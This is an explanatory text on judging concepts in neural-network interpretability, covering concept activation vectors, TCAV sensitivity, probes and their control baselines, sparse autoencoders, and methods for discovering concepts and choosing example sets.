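# Judging whether a concept is useful for explaining a model: sensitivity, separability and human interpretability

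## What a concept is inside a network, and three tests of it

Concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network does in terms of properties that people can name, such as "striped", "negative sentiment" or "true statement". It is a branch of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Much earlier interpretability work explained a single prediction by scoring the individual pixels or words of the input. These scores show which parts of one input counted as evidence, so a reader who wants a general statement about the network has to guess it from many examples. A concept-based explanation gives the general statement directly. But anyone can propose a concept, and a network has no list of the ones it relies on, so researchers need ways to judge whether a candidate is a good unit of explanation for a given network.

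### A zebra and its stripes

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", and we want to know whether the stripes led to that label. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to measure this, and a lot of later work builds on or criticizes that method.

A neural network that classifies photographs computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, starting with the pixel values, and produces another list for the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. If the layer has m activations, they are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space. The remaining layers turn that point into one score per class, and the network assigns the label with the highest score.

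No part of the network is labelled "stripes", so Kim and colleagues defined the concept by example. They gathered pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures; some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. They ran both sets through the network, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the picture as striped if the total exceeds a threshold. This divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary. A simple classifier trained to predict a concept from activations is called a probe. The probe's weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This vector is the concept direction, which Kim and colleagues named a concept activation vector,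 or CAV.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, the stripe direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a zebra produces the activations h = (3, 1). The dot product, v · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, measures how far the photograph lies in the stripe direction. A photograph of a brown cow with activations (1, 0.5) scores 1.0, so a threshold of 2 separates the two photographs.

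The gradient is the list of rates at which the zebra score changes as each activation rises. If the gradient at the zebra photograph is (0.5, −0.25), a small step along v changes the zebra score at a rate of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. In general, for an input x with activations h(x) and a score s_k for class k,

S_k(x) = ∇s_k(h(x)) · v.

A positive value means that nudging the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The full method, TCAV, reports the share of zebra photographs for which the value is positive. A concept can be present in the activations without the output responding to it. If the gradient were (0.8, −0.6) instead, the rate would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The photograph would still score 2.6 on stripes, so a probe would find them as easily as before, but a small step along the stripe direction would not change the zebra score.

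### The forms a concept can take

From here on, "concept" means a property of inputs that a person could name or learn. In practice, a set of examples, a set of labels or a feature found in the model specifies the property. Published definitions differ on how understandable a concept must be to people. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, restricts the word to notions that natural language can describe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and treat human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. The second definition has the practical advantage of letting researchers test whether a concept is interpretable instead of assuming it.

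Inside a network, a concept may be a neuron, a direction, a subspace, a region or a sparse autoencoder feature. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) expresses most of these as a function a(h) that takes the activations and returns a number, where a positive number means the concept is present.

The simplest such function returns the activation of a single neuron, a(h) = hᵢ. But a single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also appear when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

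A direction uses all the neurons at once, a(h) = v · h + b, as in the zebra example. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples count against the strong version. The weak version has plenty of support, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places, but success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another concept or model. A probe may also fail only because the researcher has defined the concept's boundary wrongly. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for white against black stones reached only 62–75%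 accuracy, but probes for "my" stones against "your" stones reached 99%.

Some concepts need more than one dimension, and the standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides the activation space into a concept subspace, meant to hold all the information about the concept, and the subspace at right angles to it, which holds everything else.

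*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the space between Monday and Tuesday on that circle does not represent "late Monday" in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activations along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing them in a different direction, off the circle, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The weekday concept looks more like seven separate states than a continuous scale, and a smooth curve through the data points does not show that the model represents anything between them.

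A region is a still looser definition of a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, also use stripes to show why one might want it. In their example, a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras has activations that form four clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, so the classifier works perfectly, but no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. A classifier with a curved boundary can still find the striped animals, because they occupy their own clusters. A region has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so Crabbé and van der Schaar instead score a class by the share of its examples that fall inside the region. That score doesn't use the network's output, so it shows where zebra photographs lie but not whether stripes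 affect the label.

The forms so far mostly start from a concept that a researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activations. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz with most entries of z equal to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z:

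‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Each entry of z is an SAE feature, and it behaves like a direction with a floor at zero, a(h) = max(0, v · h + b). Training the SAE requires no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. The features are learned by the autoencoder and are not parts of the original model, so a defect in a feature may come from the autoencoder.

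### Three tests

The first test of a candidate concept is separability, which is whether inputs with the concept produce activations recognisably different from those of inputs without it. If they don't, training will still return a direction, but that direction won't represent anything in particular. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of images yields a CAV.

Sensitivity means that the output changes when the concept's representation changes. A concept with no effect on the output explains nothing about it, however clearly it shows up in the activations. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, a method that cuts the images of a class into patches, groups similar patches into candidate concepts, and ranks the groups by importance. Asphalt is easy to recognise and appears in almost every photograph of a police van,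 but it didn't matter for the label, whereas the lettering "Police" did. Common sense is a poor substitute for this test, because the most important concept for basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

The remaining test is human interpretability. Even if a feature separates its inputs cleanly and strongly affects the output, "feature 4,112 caused this answer" is not a useful explanation unless people can work out what feature 4,112 responds to.

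Passing one test is only weak evidence that a concept will pass the others. Li and colleagues scored 200 concepts, half of them neurons and half SAE features, on measures of output effect and measures of readability. The two groups of measures correlated at only 0.0 to 0.3. The main model, Pythia-70M, is very small by current standards, though results on GPT-2 small were similar.

### How published criteria line up with the tests

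Researchers have already proposed criteria for a good concept, each set for a different purpose. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) designed a network that computes its output from a small set of learned concepts. They wanted fidelity (the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input), diversity (a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input) and grounding (people can understand each concept immediately). Ghorbani and colleagues extracted concepts from trained image classifiers and proposed meaningfulness (an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people agree on its meaning), coherency (examples resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts) and importance (the concept is necessary for predicting the class).

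Li and colleagues compared explanation methods for language models on faithfulness (how well a concept reflects the model's internal mechanism) and readability (how well people can understand it). De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) built a network around learned concepts in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. Their criteria for the concepts are representativity (they capture key features of the input), completeness (they support good performance on the task) and alignment (they correspond to things people understand).

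| List | Closest to separability | Closest to sensitivity | Closest to human interpretability | What the three tests leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Fidelity, loosely | None | Grounding | Little overlap between concepts; a small set |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Coherency, in part | Importance | Meaningfulness; coherency | Whether the prediction needs the concept |
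| Li and colleagues | None | Faithfulness | Readability | Separate readability of inputs and outputs |
| De Santis and colleagues | Representativity, loosely | Completeness, loosely | Alignment | Whether the whole set suffices for the task |

The match is weakest for fidelity and representativity. Both are properties of a whole set of concepts, and both papers encourage them by training the network to reconstruct the input from that set. A network could reconstruct images very well from a set that contains no concept a person would think to look for. Completeness is also a property of the set. Each of ten concepts might affect the output even though all ten together recover only a fraction of it.

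Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not include sensitivity or an equivalent among their criteria for concepts, because their network's output is built from the concepts. The network multiplies each concept's value by a relevance weight and adds up the results. They check whether the weights reflect true importance under a separate list of criteria for explanations: explicitness, faithfulness and stability. None of the three tests covers stability, which requires that similar inputs get similar explanations. Li and colleagues also leave stability to future work.

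Ghorbani and colleagues define importance more strictly than sensitivity, because an important concept must be necessary for the correct prediction. More stripes can raise the zebra score even if the network would still classify the photograph as a zebra without them. In that case, the output is sensitive to stripes, but they are not necessary. ACE ranks concepts by TCAV scores, which come from gradients and cannot show whether a concept is necessary, so Ghorbani and colleagues also ran experiments that come closer to testing this. When they removed the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also scattered patches of each class's top four concepts at random on a blank image. The network assigned the right label more than 80% of the time for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, for which the patches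 showed bits of skin but no animal shape.

The alignment term that De Santis and colleagues use in training deserves some suspicion. It keeps the probability that a concept is active close to a preset value, which encourages concepts to be rare and roughly on-or-off. That may help a reader, but the term doesn't measure what people understand. The evidence for alignment has to come from their study with 72 participants.

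Other papers list different criteria. *FACE* (2025) requires high faithfulness and low complexity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for explanations that are faithful, legible and broad enough to transfer across examples, and argues that no two of these are enough. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability) as a starting point for standardisation. Separability, sensitivity and human interpretability are a convenient way to sort these proposals, but the field has not agreed on them as a standard, or even on what the individual terms mean. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight measures of faithfulness and argues that the relation the word refers to is still not fully specified.

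### Two words with several meanings

"Sensitivity" causes the most confusion. Kim and colleagues use it for the derivative of a class score along a concept direction. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it for how reliably an SAE feature activates on texts similar to the ones that define it. This describes the feature's coverage and involves no model output. A feature can have poor coverage even when it looks easy to understand. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new, similar texts. Gupta and colleagues use the word for how strongly later activations respond to a small disturbance in any direction. From here on, sensitivity means how much the model's output changes when the concept's representation changes.

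"Separability" can also refer to one concept or to several. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses it for the distance between concepts, and finds that a network trained to discriminate concepts well may still represent them along directions far from perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts "causally separable" if intervening on one does not change the distribution of the other. From here on, separability means only how well activations with a concept can be told from activations without it.

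Disentanglement concerns the relations between concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports features that look largely disentangled on correlational measures, but steering with one of them (adding it to the activations) still affects several unrelated concepts.

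## Defining the concept and collecting examples

To test a concept, a researcher can either name one in advance, such as "striped", and collect examples of it, or run an algorithm on the network's activations to find candidates.

### Naming a concept or discovering one

Naming a concept suits a researcher who already has a question. Someone who suspects that an image classifier relies on gender can collect pictures of men and women and test whether it does, even if gender was not one of the classifier's labels. Kim and colleagues did this with two widely used networks and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

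The drawback is that people only test the concepts they think of. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. For example, few people would have thought of testing jerseys to explain how a network recognises basketball.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, use this distinction to explain SAEs' mixed results. When researchers know the concept beforehand, simpler methods often work better. In one evaluation they review, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. An SAE only approximates the activations, so it loses some information. SAEs have done better on open questions,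 such as which concepts predict clicks on news headlines. Peng and colleagues add that results on known concepts have been improving.

A researcher can also combine the two approaches by discovering a candidate concept, describing it, and then collecting fresh examples and testing it as if someone had named it from the start.

### How discovery methods propose candidates

ACE, the method behind the basketball result, works on one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 training images per class and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gave about 7,250 segments per class. Coarse segments tend to contain whole objects, and fine ones contain textures and colours. The researchers resized each segment to fit the network's input, padded the rest with grey, and recorded the network's activations at a late layer.

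Next they grouped the segments into 25 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until they stop changing. They kept the 40 segments closest to each centre and discarded clusters that had few members or came from only a few images. A single photograph of a lawn, for example, can yield many similar patches of grass even if grass isn't typical of the class. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and its segments are the positive examples for a CAV.

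ACE groups image segments by how similar the network's activations for them are, so a cluster need not look coherent to a person. Most did. When 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. But ACE also returned apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these differently.

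In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) also object that each segment can belong to only one cluster and that the padding around it may distort the activations. Their method uses plain rectangular crops, each of which can contain several concepts. It selects images by their predicted label rather than their true one, so that the concepts cover the network's mistakes. When a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel", CRAFT traced the error to concepts resembling dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people shovelling.

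CRAFT finds its concepts by matrix factorisation. It stacks the activations of n crops into a table A, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UVᵀ.

Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that K-means and SAEs solve the same problem under different constraints. It also compares three methods on three image networks. In the table, lower is better for both measures, and instability is how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

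| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each example contains exactly one concept | 0.66–0.84 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | Directions are perpendicular | 0.54–0.73 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers in U or V | 0.57–0.75 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only a few concepts per example | Not compared | Not compared |

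Principal component analysis reconstructs the activations best, but it finds directions along which the examples vary. It could miss the dog's head in a set of dog pictures, because every picture has one.

Training the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points can produce very different concepts, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They give a small example of why data alone may not settle which concepts are correct. Suppose a layer shows only two patterns, u and v, equally often. One explanation is that one concept always produces u and another always produces v. Another is that one concept, present three quarters of the time, produces u in two thirds of cases and v in the others, while a second concept, present the rest of the time, always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, but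 they differ on which concept is present when v appears. A discovered concept is therefore a hypothesis about the network, and it is worth checking whether it reappears in a second run.

### Positive and negative examples

A named concept needs a positive set of examples that show it and a negative set of examples that don't. The positive set can be small. With only 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which a network's representation of a dumbbell included an arm. But arms are easy to picture, so 30 examples may not be enough for other concepts.

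The negative set can look like an afterthought, but it partly defines the concept. This is easiest to see when the direction is simply the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activations of the positives) − (mean activations of the negatives).

The concept direction is the average activation of the concept examples minus the average activation of the negative examples, so the choice of negatives matters as much as the choice of concept examples. In an invented example, a layer's first activation rises with stripes and its second rises when a flat texture fills the frame. The striped examples are mostly close-ups of fabric and average (4, 3). If the negatives are random photographs averaging (1, 0), the direction is (3, 3), which responds to close-ups as much as to stripes. If the negatives are close-ups of dotted and meshed fabric averaging (1, 3), the direction is (3, 0), which responds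 only to stripes.

*EasySteer* (2025), which presents a toolkit for steering language models, describes negative examples as either the opposite of the concept or unrelated to it. For negative sentiment, contrasting negative reviews with positive ones gives a direction from praise to complaint, while contrasting them with weather reports may give one that partly means "is a review". In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues changed only the negative set for concepts in skin-lesion images, and this changed both the accuracy of the CAVs and their similarity to one another.

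Random negatives also add noise, since each draw gives a slightly different direction. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables and text. Increasing N is easy because random examples are plentiful, whereas a concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has only about 50 examples on average. But the result holds the positive examples fixed, so adding random photographs makes the direction more stable without correcting for unrepresentative positives, such as 30 atypical pictures of stripes.

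### Relative concepts

Kim and colleagues call a CAV relative when its negatives are examples of related concepts, like the dotted and meshed fabrics above. The negatives for stripes are the combined pictures of dots and mesh, while those for dots are the combined pictures of stripes and mesh. This helps because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping directions when a researcher trains each against random images.

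A relative direction compares one concept with another, so its results should be read as comparisons. If the zebra score rises along the "stripes against dots" direction, stripes may be raising it or dots may be lowering it.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) describes a similar choice for language models. A property with K possible values gives K directions if each value is contrasted with all the others, or K(K − 1)/2 if each pair of values gets its own direction. The days of the week would therefore give 7 or 21 directions. Pairwise directions suit questions that compare two specific days, such as Monday and Tuesday, while a single direction is enough for "Monday or not".

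### One network explained with two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of examples matters in practice by explaining one network twice, with a different set of labelled images each time. The network was a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The two image sets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of the Broden dataset.

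They first predicted the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. Next they used NetDissect, which labels single neurons with the concept they respond to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels with the two datasets. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

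Finally, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only about 0.08. Yet the CAVs worked well on their own datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

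These results differ in how much they prove. Part of the hockey difference may come from the available labels, since an explanation can't mention ice rinks if the dataset has no label for them. The low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence than it appears, because many different directions can separate the same two groups in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Trying each CAV on the other dataset's images would be a more direct test. The neuron labels are a more serious problem, because a reader would take "horse" as a fact about the neuron. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example images that resemble the network's training data, though they admit that there are few labelled datasets to choose from. They tested each method on only one network.

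### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the prediction "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network detects a bed and infers a bedroom. If so, beds should be easier to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to predict concepts from the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision. This score is high when images with the label rank above those without it, and it adjusts for how common each label is.

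The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as those describing a bird's parts and 65.9% for the species. For each of ten random scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts, according to an existing explanation method, was harder to learn than the scene itself. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for the concept "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub".

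Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a concept must be easy to learn for the explanation to be correct. That seems too strong, for two reasons. First, the comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier trained on the activations of an already trained network. (Using activations from a scene-trained network made no significant difference, but that network hadn't been trained on the concepts either.) Second, a network can combine several weak cues into a strong one. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. Real cues overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but "bathroom" could still be easier to recognise than anything in it.

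The finding weakens such an explanation but doesn't refute it. It counts against the simple account in which the network first identifies a toilet reliably and then uses that to classify the scene as a bathroom. It also makes it more plausible that the network recognises bathrooms by their general look and that toilets merely happen to be there. Only an intervention on the concept can distinguish these two accounts. If a well-trained probe with plenty of examples can't find the concept at all, the researcher has no usable direction to intervene on, and the explanation has little support.

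### Pairs that differ in one property

The cleanest examples are pairs that differ only in the concept. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels the shared topic and wording, which should leave mostly the difference in truth. It also leaves the difference between "star" and "planet", so each word should appear equally often in true and false sentences across the whole set.

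Pairs of contrasting examples are useful only if the model can tell the two examples apart. The small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 64 of 200 factual prompts from one common dataset. That is a lower bound on how many of the facts it knows, but a "truth direction" built from facts it doesn't know would mean little. To avoid this problem, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) keeps only sentences on which the model gets the grammar right, in pairs such as "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars".

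Good prompt pairs are hard to write. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that prompts meant to differ in one concept often also differ in length, syntax or answer format. The direction may then encode those differences. Many papers use only simple word pairs. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reuses 27 concepts from earlier work, with word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts".

For photographs, exact pairs rarely exist. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) matches each picture of, say, a handwritten 2 with a picture of a 3 to minimize the total distance between paired activations. This assumes that nearby activations mean similar style and stroke width. Matching helps in studying individual pairs, but it can't correct for a badly chosen set of pictures. If every picture gets exactly one partner, the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages,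 however the researcher pairs them.

### Why each step needs its own data

When a layer has more activations than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. This would be easy with 60 pictures and 2,000 activations, for example. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence for a concept, and Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images.

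Choosing settings, such as which layer to use, also requires separate data. If a researcher tries 20 layers and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of each dataset to learn the explanations, 20% to tune settings and 20% for the reported results. Both halves of a pair, or all crops of one photograph, should go into the same portion, or the test data will contain near-copies of the training data.

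Splitting the examples at random doesn't remove a flaw they all share. If every striped example is a close-up of fabric, the held-out ones are too, and a probe that detects close-ups instead of stripes will pass. The final test should therefore include examples from another source or, for text, sentences built on a different template.

### A checklist before testing

- Write down the concept in a sentence, and note whether someone named it or an algorithm found it.
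- For a discovered concept, rerun the method with another random seed or subset, then collect fresh examples.
- State what the negatives are, and repeat the analysis with a second negative set.
- Compare positives and negatives for differences in background, length, format and source.
- Use examples that resemble the model's training data, and check that the model can handle them.
- Draw enough random negatives for the direction to stop moving between draws.
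- Record how well a probe learns the concept, and treat a low score as a warning.
- Keep separate data for fitting the direction, choosing the layer and settings, and the final test.

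## Testing whether the concept is separable in activation space

Once a researcher has positive and negative examples, the first question is whether the network's activations tell them apart.

### Training and scoring a probe

The basic test is to train a linear probe on one layer's activations, as in the zebra example, score it on held-out examples, and repeat at other layers.

Language models produce activations for every token (a word or part of one), so the researcher also has to pick a position, such as the last token, or average the activations over the passage.

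The usual measures of separability are accuracy and AUROC. In an invented example, a stripe probe gives three striped pictures scores of 3.1, 2.6 and 1.4, and three plain pictures scores of 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. With a threshold of 2 it classifies five of the six correctly, and with a threshold of 0.5 only four. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is the fraction of striped-plain pairs in which the striped picture scores higher. Here that is eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A low accuracy with a high AUROC usually means that the threshold is in the wrong place, not that the two groups are poorly separated.

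Some researchers compare distances instead of training a classifier. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, divided the average distance between examples of two concepts by the average distance within each concept. A ratio of 1 means no separation. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, the ratio was 1.41 for computer science sentences against Shakespeare quotations, but only 1.01 for hateful tweets against other tweets. The ratio combines all 2,880 activations, so a concept that occupies a single direction barely changes it. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that poor separation on their measures doesn't make classification impossible. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how prominent a concept is than of whether it is separable.

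### What a high score has to beat

If 90% of the test pictures have no stripes, a classifier that always answers "not striped" is right 90% of the time. A classifier's accuracy should therefore be compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

A harder baseline is a classifier that sees only a superficial part of the input. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe reached 93% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the majority class and 84.7% for a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb. Most of the probe's gain over the majority-class baseline was therefore possible without identifying the sentence's subject.

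*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for signs that a model was trained on a test's questions. It requires a probe to beat the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the text. A probe that beats such a baseline may still be responding to a nuisance attribute, a property that tends to accompany the concept.

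### Why a powerful probe can succeed almost anywhere

The early layers of an image classifier still carry nearly all the information in the pixels. A large neural network trained on those activations could learn to recognise stripes for itself, so its success would not show whether the original classifier has a concept of stripes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

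Their remedy is to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Run" might always count as an adjective, for example. A probe can only do well on the control task by identifying the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

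selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
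| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the linear probe and the larger nonlinear probe are about equally accurate. But the nonlinear probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Its mistakes are another reason for doubt. It often labelled names such as "Systems" as plural proper nouns, perhaps because it combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name to form a new category. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

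Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. Probes on layer 1 are more accurate than probes on layer 2 but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which gives the probe a shortcut. Raw accuracy can therefore peak at the layer where words are easiest to recognise instead of the layer where the concept is clearest. Wang and colleagues used selectivity instead of raw scores to track 12 concepts across the layers of two small language models.

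A high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful. If word identity is easy to read from the activations, any label attached to words is easy to read too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model for answers. The method scored 74% on the control task, which would make it the least selective one tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a different score: the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs more bits, even if its accuracy is the same.

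### Random labels have to follow the shortcut

Hewitt and Liang's control works because its labels follow a pattern that a probe could memorise. Researchers probing other concepts need to work out what a probe could memorise in their own data. For stripes, it might be the species of animal, so the control would give each species a random label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between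 activations and labels. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so their predictions depended on something besides position.

A common but much weaker control shuffles the labels one example at a time. No probe, however powerful, can predict patternless labels on new examples, so the score should be at chance. A higher score points to an error, such as duplicates shared between the training and test sets. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that probes with random labels stayed at or below 53% at every layer, against 99% or more for the real distinction. This control is a sensible check on the procedure, but it doesn't measure what the probe can memorise.

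*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from this control. A linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's multiple-choice answers with 32% accuracy, while an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most, reached 88%. An attention probe with random labels reached only 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing between four options. The paper concludes that the successful probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation. But a probe that did a lot of extra computation would also fail to generalise from random labels. The 88% accuracy may well reflect an answer the model has already computed, but the random-label result isn't evidence for that.

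### Comparing with an untrained network

Another baseline uses the same architecture with random weights. An untrained network has learned no concepts, but it passes on much of the information in its input, and a probe can pick that up. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher trains the same probe on B untrained copies of the network and calculates

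p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On BERT, a language model from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on untrained copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

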